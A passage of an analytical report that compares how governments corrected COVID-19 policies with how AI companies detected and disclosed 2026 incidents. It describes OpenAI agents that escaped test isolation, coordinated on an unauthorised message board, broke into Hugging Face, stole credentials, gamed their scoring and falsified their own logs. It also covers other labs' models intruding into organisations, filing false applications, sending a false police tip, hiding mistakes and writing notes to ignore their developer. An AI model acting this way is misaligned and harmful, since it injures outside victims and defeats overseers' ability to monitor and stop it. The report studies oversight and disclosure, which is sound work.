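By 18 March, officials were asking for advice on a possible London lockdown (DHSC and SAGE, *SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020*). On 22 March, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote privately to Johnson that many Londoners were ignoring the government's advice or found it unclear. Johnson announced a national lockdown the next evening, 21 days after the modellers' warning and 61 days after SAGE's first meeting.

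### The cost of a week

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on these decisions on 20 November 2025, after hearing 166 witnesses. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". She rejected the argument that the lockdown was a mistake, because by 23 March the governments of the United Kingdom had no acceptable alternative. But according to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), they had put themselves in that position. Earlier voluntary restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

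Hallett also concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. In a statement on the *Module 2 Report*, she cited modelling by Ferguson's team which suggested that the earlier start would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator objected to how the Inquiry had presented this number. Humpherson (2026) wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the summary was wrong to say modelling had "established" the reduction. Ferguson had also confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the Inquiry's summary described the effect of moving only the lockdown.

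Suppose, as an invented example, that infections doubled every four days before the voluntary measures of 16 March and every ten days between then and the lockdown a week later. Moving only the lockdown to 16 March would have removed a week of slow growth, in which infections multiplied by 1.6, and cut the wave by about 38%. Moving both steps a week earlier would have removed a week of fast growth, in which infections multiplied by 3.4, and cut the wave by about 70%. The Inquiry's figure of 48% therefore probably exaggerates what an earlier lockdown could have done on its own.

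The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), replied in a letter with the same title that the word "established" was too definitive, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

Other critics reject the finding itself. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reported Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's view that the Inquiry had treated speculative modelling as fact. UnHerd (2025) cited a review's finding, drawn from many studies, that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. However, an average over many lockdowns is poor evidence about the effect of starting one week earlier when infections are growing fast. If restrictions reduce infections at all, starting them when fewer people are infected should make the first wave smaller.

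The number of deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented is much less certain, and the estimate covers only the first wave. The Inquiry did not claim that locking down earlier would have reduced Britain's total death toll, which reached 227,000 by 2023.

### Who could say that the policy was failing

In Britain, scientists criticised the plan openly while ministers were still deciding. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), some later joined Independent SAGE, a group led by the government's former chief scientific adviser David King that advised ministers, the press and the public. Criticism inside the government was weaker. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that the team coordinating the later response was closed to outside voices and that its advice met little challenge.

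In May 2022, the Chinese Communist Party's top committee ordered officials to fight anyone who distorted, doubted or rejected zero-COVID. When the head of the WHO called the policy unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Chinese researchers could still publish forecasts of what would happen if the policy ended, but protesters who demanded its end risked arrest.

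Britain took three weeks from the modellers' warning to the lockdown, and China took more than eight months from the start of the Shanghai lockdown to the main reopening. This comparison makes Britain look better than it should, because its ministers expected hospitals to collapse within weeks. In China, the harm from the policy built up slowly, and reopening was also very risky.

Other governments that had tried to keep the virus out are a fairer comparison with China. In 2021 Australia published the vaccination rates at which it would relax its rules, and in October New Zealand announced that it would gradually stop trying to eliminate the virus. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, also announced a plan that year to live with the virus, and vaccinated about 80% of its people before reopening. A politically centralized government can therefore leave such a policy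 in an orderly way, though Singapore's leaders had not banned discussion of doing so.

Of the two countries, only Britain held an independent inquiry. It could legally demand evidence, and it obtained private messages that the government had gone to court to withhold. But it was slow. Johnson announced it in May 2021 (Weightmans, *Six months since inception*, 2022), and it formally began in June 2022 (Legal Action Group, *Public inquiries are needed for far more than just establishing what happened*). The UK government (2026) published its response to the findings on 25 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown.

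In Britain, the Institute for Government called for a rapid review in the summer of 2020 so that ministers could learn from the first wave of COVID-19 before the second. In China, the party leadership declared a "decisive victory" over the virus in February 2023 without an independent inquiry.

### Leaders who cling to a policy

Xi had tied the party's reputation to zero-COVID and defended the policy again at the party congress in October 2022. A leader who has done this can't change course without appearing to admit a mistake. Being responsible for a decision can make it harder to abandon even without an audience. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide money between the divisions of an imaginary company. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

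The timing in China fits this explanation, because the first relaxation came 20 days after the congress ended. This is weak evidence, since infections were also rising that month. Once the leadership decided to reverse the policy, it did so in less than four weeks. Control of the press may have made the reversal easier, because the leaders did not have to explain it to journalists or an opposition. Xi's commitment may have done more harm to preparations for reopening, since any official who openly planned for it would have seemed to doubt the policy.

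Elected leaders also keep failing policies too long. On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised the British government to consider a short lockdown to stop a second wave. Johnson wanted to avoid another national lockdown and repeatedly changed course. On 14 October Simon Case, the country's most senior civil servant, warned colleagues in a message that the government lacked the credibility to impose rules days after deciding against them. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice, so this correction took about twice as long as the one in March. Hallett called repeating the earlier failings "inexcusable", since by then ministers had better data, more tests and ample warning.

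Scotland's government, which controlled its own health policy, used strict local measures that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown until the winter. Northern Ireland's government had the same freedom, but disputes between its ministers caused restrictions to lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25%. Public criticism and Scotland's example did not make Johnson act sooner, and the next general election, when voters could remove him, was not due until 2024.

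## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Governments had weeks or months to notice that a COVID-19 policy was failing, but an AI incident can leave far less time. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, AI agents got past the controls that isolated them and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task on a computer by itself.) The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

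No person had told the agents to attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI, which operated the agents, and Hugging Face, the victim, had separate records, and both published detailed accounts. Each could investigate and speak publicly without the other's permission, so detection and disclosure were distributed, but only OpenAI could switch off the models.

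| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
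| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23, 25 and 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models in stages |

### Warnings that did not reach the leaders

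OpenAI had three chances to act before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents meant to work alone were leaving messages for one another, and that some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents in a hacking test and found that those agents were also using a message board. The on-call staff let the test continue.

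The third chance came on 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the repair, agents were on the internet again.

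OpenAI had closed one route out of the test environment but had not changed the conditions that led agents to look for routes. For example, many of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that weaknesses in escalating the early warnings had contributed to the incident. The leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although eight days earlier on-call incident response staff had found agents using a message board.

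Part of the explanation is that OpenAI treated some events as security incidents and others as safety incidents, and this one needed specialists in both. An engineer who sees a broken server will naturally repair it, while a researcher who studies whether models follow their instructions might have worried more about why separate agents had started to cooperate. OpenAI also had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later promised clearer rules about who can stop a test, which suggests that staff had not been sure who could.

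Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone suppressed information as officials did in Wuhan. OpenAI has not described anyone ordering staff to keep quiet or punishing them for speaking. But as in Wuhan, people close to the danger saw signs of it weeks before the people with the most authority understood them. A company can therefore have a long detection lag without a cover-up.

This account of the failure comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is credible on the points it covers, because the company was admitting a mistake. But OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue on 27 June, and in late August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and used the stronger wording "should have" in a blog post published the same day.

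Stopping the test on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July and the problem returned within days. Telling the right people what the agents were doing would have been more valuable, because they could then have redesigned the tests before restarting them.

### How the two companies found the connection

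Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". It probably recognised the intrusion on Monday 13 July, since it cut off the agents' access that day, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents' last action that Hugging Face could recover was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, according to an extract from its timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

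The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised its users to replace their access credentials. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose. OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

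OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned its internal network, which the agents had turned to after losing access to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff, Willison (2026) reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

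Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the account that the agents used for storage. OpenAI would therefore have found it hard to hide its role, even if it had wanted to. It announced its involvement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the public had not known until then which model was behind the attack.

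The incident is good evidence for having independent bodies that can detect a problem. Hugging Face noticed the attack six days before the alert at OpenAI, and published a warning before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's security staff, since a company can see its own servers better than someone else's, but that is also why victims should be able to speak without the developer's permission.

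Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with its own engineers, computers and detailed logs. The agents also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI (2026) found four such accounts, on four services, during its own review and reported them in an update on 28 July. A small business without security staff might never notice such an intrusion, and would depend on the developer to tell it.

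Hugging Face could also protect only itself. The agents kept working inside OpenAI for six days after Hugging Face expelled them. Sabin reported that on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert that day. Hugging Face had recognised the attack but did not know whom to call, and OpenAI, which could stop the models, had not yet recognised what they were doing.

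### The four lags at each company

OpenAI's lags depend heavily on whether they are counted from the Hugging Face intrusion or from its agents' earlier break-out. The intrusion took place on 11 July, and OpenAI recognised it as its own agents' work on 20 July. The break-out began on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the route that the company later identified. Recognition of the break-out dates from 27 June, when on-call staff who could have recommended a stop learned what the agents were doing.

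| Interval | Hugging Face: intrusion of 11 July | OpenAI: same intrusion | OpenAI: break-out of 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 13 July | 20 July | 27 June |
| Detection lag | 2 days | 9 days | 32 days |
| Notification lag | Up to 3 days to users and law enforcement | Same day to Hugging Face | 9 days to the software's maker; 23 days to Hugging Face |
| Containment lag | Same day | None at Hugging Face, which had already ended the attack; 9 days to the last model shutdown | 23 days to a block on the test; 32 days to the last model shutdown |
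| Disclosure lag | 3 days | 1 day | 24 days |

OpenAI was quick to disclose by the second column of lags but slow by the third, because nearly all the delay came before its leaders knew that their agents had attacked another company. Once they knew, they told the victim that day and the public the next. Before then, the knowledge was spread among people who did not combine it. If the team that saw the signs in late May had the authority to stop the test, OpenAI's detection lag for the first break-out falls to almost nothing, but its disclosure lag rises to about eight weeks.

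OpenAI's technical report gives no date for any notice to a government authority, so the table covers only the victim and the software's maker.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely and removed the agents' network access. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models that had led the attack. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It then found another version of a model from the family still running, despite the 23 July report, and shut it down on 29 July. A developer cannot be sure it has stopped its models without an accurate list of where they are running.

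### Commercial models blocked the investigation

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial AI models hosted by other companies. Those companies' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company estimated that it finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 came from China. An American company therefore used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American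 models.

This is an argument against developer concentration. If a few companies supplied every capable model and used similar filters, a victim could find all of them unavailable when it most needed help. A second supplier helped here for much the same reason that having several makers of virus tests helped South Korea in 2020.

However, more suppliers of unrestricted models would also help attackers. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Developers can instead give trusted security teams a version with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack. The outside researchers who later investigated the incident ran into the same kind of filter until OpenAI lifted it for them.

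Such programmes work best if defenders join before they need them. They also let the developer decide who may investigate, which is a problem when the developer's own agents are the attackers. A victim that runs a model on its own computers avoids this problem but needs the hardware and staff to do so, and many of Hugging Face's customers would have neither.

### OpenAI centralizes its response

However, OpenAI decided after the intrusion to centralize its own incident response, so that a single set of rules would cover both security failures and misbehaving models. The rules are to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system, inform those affected or restart the work.

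OpenAI's target is for monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts summon responders at any hour, who can end the experiment. Under a new default, the most important change for speed, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being summoned that the alert is false.

On 27 June, the on-call staff kept the test running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have needed a reason to continue, and they could not have dismissed the alert as false because they had already traced it to real behaviour by agents. If the company had classed the alert as serious, the test would have stopped that day.

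OpenAI is therefore centralizing the rules while giving the people on duty more power to act. This avoids the main drawback of a chain of command, since a responder can stop a test at 3 a.m. without first finding an executive. It will also produce more false alarms. Researchers may object if they lose a week's work to one, but the tradeoff is reasonable because staff can usually restart a test.

When OpenAI published the plan, it was still building tools to find and halt tests across all its systems, and a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. The company also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this attack, so it may still miss an incident that looks different.

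Other measures delayed OpenAI's own work. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI accepted these delays after the attack had become public. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have done the same if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and only OpenAI had found it.

Centralizing the response should help information reach the right people inside OpenAI, but it does less for people outside. The plan leaves it to designated staff to notify affected parties "where appropriate", so the company still decides when a victim needs to know. A single office with that power could warn victims sooner than many teams unsure whether to act, or it could withhold every warning.

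### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

Pressure for a fuller account began within days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack. The next day Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face published its own technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's. OpenAI had already said on 21 July that it would share more after its investigation, so outside pressure may have affected the timing or the detail more than the decision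 to publish.

OpenAI also let in outsiders. On 29 July it reached an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

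The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about which models had taken part, what the agents had done and why, and whether they had tried to hide it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

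At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 records, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted gaps, and OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit. To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board during the attack.

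Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the investigation was narrow. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. This left out the signs that a team saw in late May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for improvement. So no independent investigator has examined why the warnings did not reach OpenAI's leaders, which is the most important question for anyone comparing institutions.

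OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It stood by those conclusions but acknowledged that its investigators knew a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. Any investigator that depends on voluntary access will face this problem, however honest its staff.

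Many of the records were millions of words long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR found no case of it lying but could not rule that out. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although it might have made similar mistakes.

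Even so, the investigation corrected OpenAI's 21 July statement that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test. METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of starting to communicate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Keeping the answers secret would therefore not have removed the motive. Forlini had found that OpenAI's report omitted the exact wording of the agents' instructions. METR reported that the instructions told the agents to use only the intended method.

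Other findings affect how much anyone should trust a developer's own records. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of the entries showing what they did, although all the cases that METR found were small trials. After the period that METR studied, the agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's logs were a second record, kept on another company's computers. Investigators will need such records more as agents get better at altering the developer's.

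METR also found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Hugging Face's response on 13 July ended an attack that was already weakening. If those runs had continued, a two-day delay in detection might have done the company much more harm.

METR's investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, while the British inquiry into COVID-19 took years. But METR could only request evidence, without the British inquiry's power to demand what the government wanted to withhold. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

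## How long other AI incidents of 2026 stayed unknown

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents within two days. Most other organisations whose systems AI models entered in 2026 learned of it weeks or months later, from the model's developer. Their cases, which involve OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, became public one by one between late July and October.

### The incidents and their dates

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australians first heard of the intrusion from their prime minister on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

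Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. A faulty set-up gave the models internet access they should not have had. Google's Gemini got into systems at three companies, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). One of Meta's models broke into an outside service, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Claude models broke into systems at three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later found a fourth case.

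Two other incidents were not break-ins. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model that was meant to practise on a copy of a visa form filed 20 incomplete applications on the US State Department's real website. An Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after researchers deliberately connected it. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

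| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who recognised it | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Google: three companies | May | Irregular, late July | – | 18 September |
| Meta: outside service | May | Irregular, late July | – | August |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
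| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | – | October |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Early October | By 9 October |
| UK testers: Claude Mythos 5 | – | UK AI Security Institute | – | 4 August |

Six of the eight have enough dates to estimate the lags.

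| Incident | Detection lag | Notification lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Google: three companies | 2 to 3 months | – | About 7 weeks |
| Meta: outside service | 2 to 3 months | – | Under 6 weeks |
| Anthropic: three organisations | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks | Under 6 weeks |
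| Anthropic: false police tip | 2 to 3 months | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks |

Many of these figures are rough because the companies gave only the month, not the day. The date for Meta is especially uncertain because it comes from Constantin, who places all the Irregular cases in May, although Anthropic's earliest case happened in January.

For every incident in the table, detection probably took longer than disclosure. The developers or their contractor had records of what the models did, but nobody had read them with this danger in mind. Anthropic reached two of the first three victim organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

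The table leaves out containment because most of the activity had ended before anyone recognised it. In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security systems limited the damage by automatically removing the package after about an hour, but 15 computers had already installed it. Nobody at Anthropic knew for months that a model was responsible.

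### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, citing that disclosure as the reason, Anthropic began searching 141,006 records of its own hacking tests. It saw signs of trouble the same day and stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had identified three intrusions, and on 27 July it told the affected organisations and Irregular. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection before the search.

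Irregular said it told all the relevant developers in late July. The dates suggest that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic then alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted Google and Meta. The last step is an inference, since Irregular was also investigating by then and might have found the Google and Meta cases another way.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its past tests and training runs and found the Medicare intrusion. Anthropic discovered its fourth case in August, while collecting records for METR, the research organisation that had also investigated OpenAI. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records from tests in which Claude had internet access.

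Every break-in with a known date of recognition was recognized after 21 July, although the earliest happened in January. This is good evidence that one developer's public disclosure can help others detect break-ins sooner. A confidential report to a government would have had the same effect only if officials had passed on the warning.

But the developers were less independent than they looked. OpenAI's models had also been involved in incidents in Irregular's tests, so one supplier's faulty set-up had affected four companies. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Constantin points out that the four companies disclosed the problem separately over seven weeks, which made a single fault look like several unrelated break-outs. An office that received all four reports in late July could have spotted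 the common cause immediately and asked whether Irregular had other customers.

### Why the total number is unknown

These cases are a small part of what developers have recorded. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Some agents escaped their test environments or gave themselves extra access, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and unpublished information for the report. Many of the 44 incidents were probably too minor to count as serious.

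A count of known cases cannot reveal how many remain unknown, because it depends on two unknown quantities:

known incidents = share found × all incidents

The 44 known cases would imply 55 in all if developers find 80% of incidents, or 440 if they find 10%. A rise in the count could mean either that models are misbehaving more or that people are looking harder. The cluster of cases after 21 July came at least partly from people looking harder.

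Two independent searches of the same records could help estimate how many incidents remain unknown. Suppose the first finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second search found half of the first search's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. The two searches together found 50, leaving roughly ten that neither found.

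Anthropic came close to doing this. After finding the fourth intrusion, it searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring about that kind of incident at Anthropic, but the company ran both searches and relied on its own models, so both may have missed the same incidents. The search also did not lead Anthropic to the false police tip, which it detected only in late September, after publishing this result. The tip may have been less severe or in records outside the search.

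The table also makes detection look faster than it is. By early December 2026, the table could include an October incident only if someone had found it within about two months, so incidents that take longer to find are still missing. It also omits any incident that a company has found and kept secret, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often companies suppress information.

### Reasons for late disclosure

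OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Although the agent had finished, the delay was risky because a human attacker could still have found the flaw it had used.

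The notice then moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it. Documents later released to parliament show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI accounts for the first 29 of the 43 days between 12 August and the public announcement, and the government for the other 14. Some of the government's delay was reasonable, since officials had to confirm the flaw and repair the portal before drawing attention to it.

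Anthropic took the opposite approach in July and published within six days, before it fully understood what had happened. This led it to wrongly describe the intrusions as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by its models, because Claude had repeatedly said it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after concluding that its models tended to dismiss strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and took harmful actions to finish their task.

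OpenAI's early explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face was also wrong. But victims can change their passwords without knowing why a model attacked them, so developers can warn them within days and publish an explanation later, marked as provisional.

Google did not plan to tell the public about the incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google thought they did not require public disclosure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google confirmed them on 18 September, and only because The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. Google had some reasons for its view: Gemini had stopped each time it identified the company as real, Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular had changed its tests. However, other developers could have learned from the case, and outsiders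 had no way to check Google's judgement that it was minor. A press enquiry led to the disclosure, but reporters can only ask about an incident if somebody tells them about it.

Companies also have financial reasons to say little. A candid report records what went wrong and when the company knew, which Hoefer notes could help someone sue or prosecute the company. It is hard to show that such motives caused a particular delay. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip in October, the same month it filed to sell shares to the public. This suggests that companies don't always hide bad news when money is at stake, though a company selling shares may also fear the legal consequences of leaving something out.

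How a company classifies an event can also keep it from the public. OpenAI did not at first disclose that its models had been active on a wiki. SiliconANGLE reported that the company saw this as another example of misbehaviour it had already described in its research, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and announced it the next day. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Under such a system, an event that does not fit the definition of an incident never reaches the people who decide on disclosure, so it can stay unknown without anyone concealing it. Wuhan's market rule similarly kept cases out of the official count.

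### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the company's safety and alignment teams. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends.

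The company released six reports the same day. In one, a model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developer's messages. In others, models hid mistakes, invented data or uploaded files to the public internet without asking. The earliest case dated from October 2025 and became public about 11 months later.

The deadlines are weakest for the incidents in which outsiders have most at stake. If OpenAI had applied them to the Medicare intrusion from 12 August, the six-day target would have expired on 20 August and the 12-day target on 28 August. But an intrusion into a government's computers is complex and involves another organisation, so it would probably have gone on the slowest track. OpenAI also decides which track each case goes on. An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal only to the company's own senior leaders. An analyst quoted in ABC News'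 *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) called the system a step in the right direction but said it "remains internal and voluntary".

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, about three weeks after setting up this route for internal appeals, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

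The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is not clear from the public evidence who is right. A company may legitimately punish staff for sharing secrets, and some details of a security flaw would be dangerous if attackers learned them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed a researcher over contact with the outside organisation it had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may now avoid such contact, even if the company did not intend this.

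OpenAI punished researchers who were close to a danger, as the authorities in Wuhan punished Li Wenliang. But Li faced the police, whereas the researchers lost their jobs and could still publish their objections, which a news agency reported alongside the company's account. Their freedom to speak limits the company's control over the story, but they no longer have the access to OpenAI's records that they would need to notice the next problem.

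Clear written permission would make such disputes less likely. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement covers the company's four intrusions and initially runs for eight weeks.

### Pauses and the halt system

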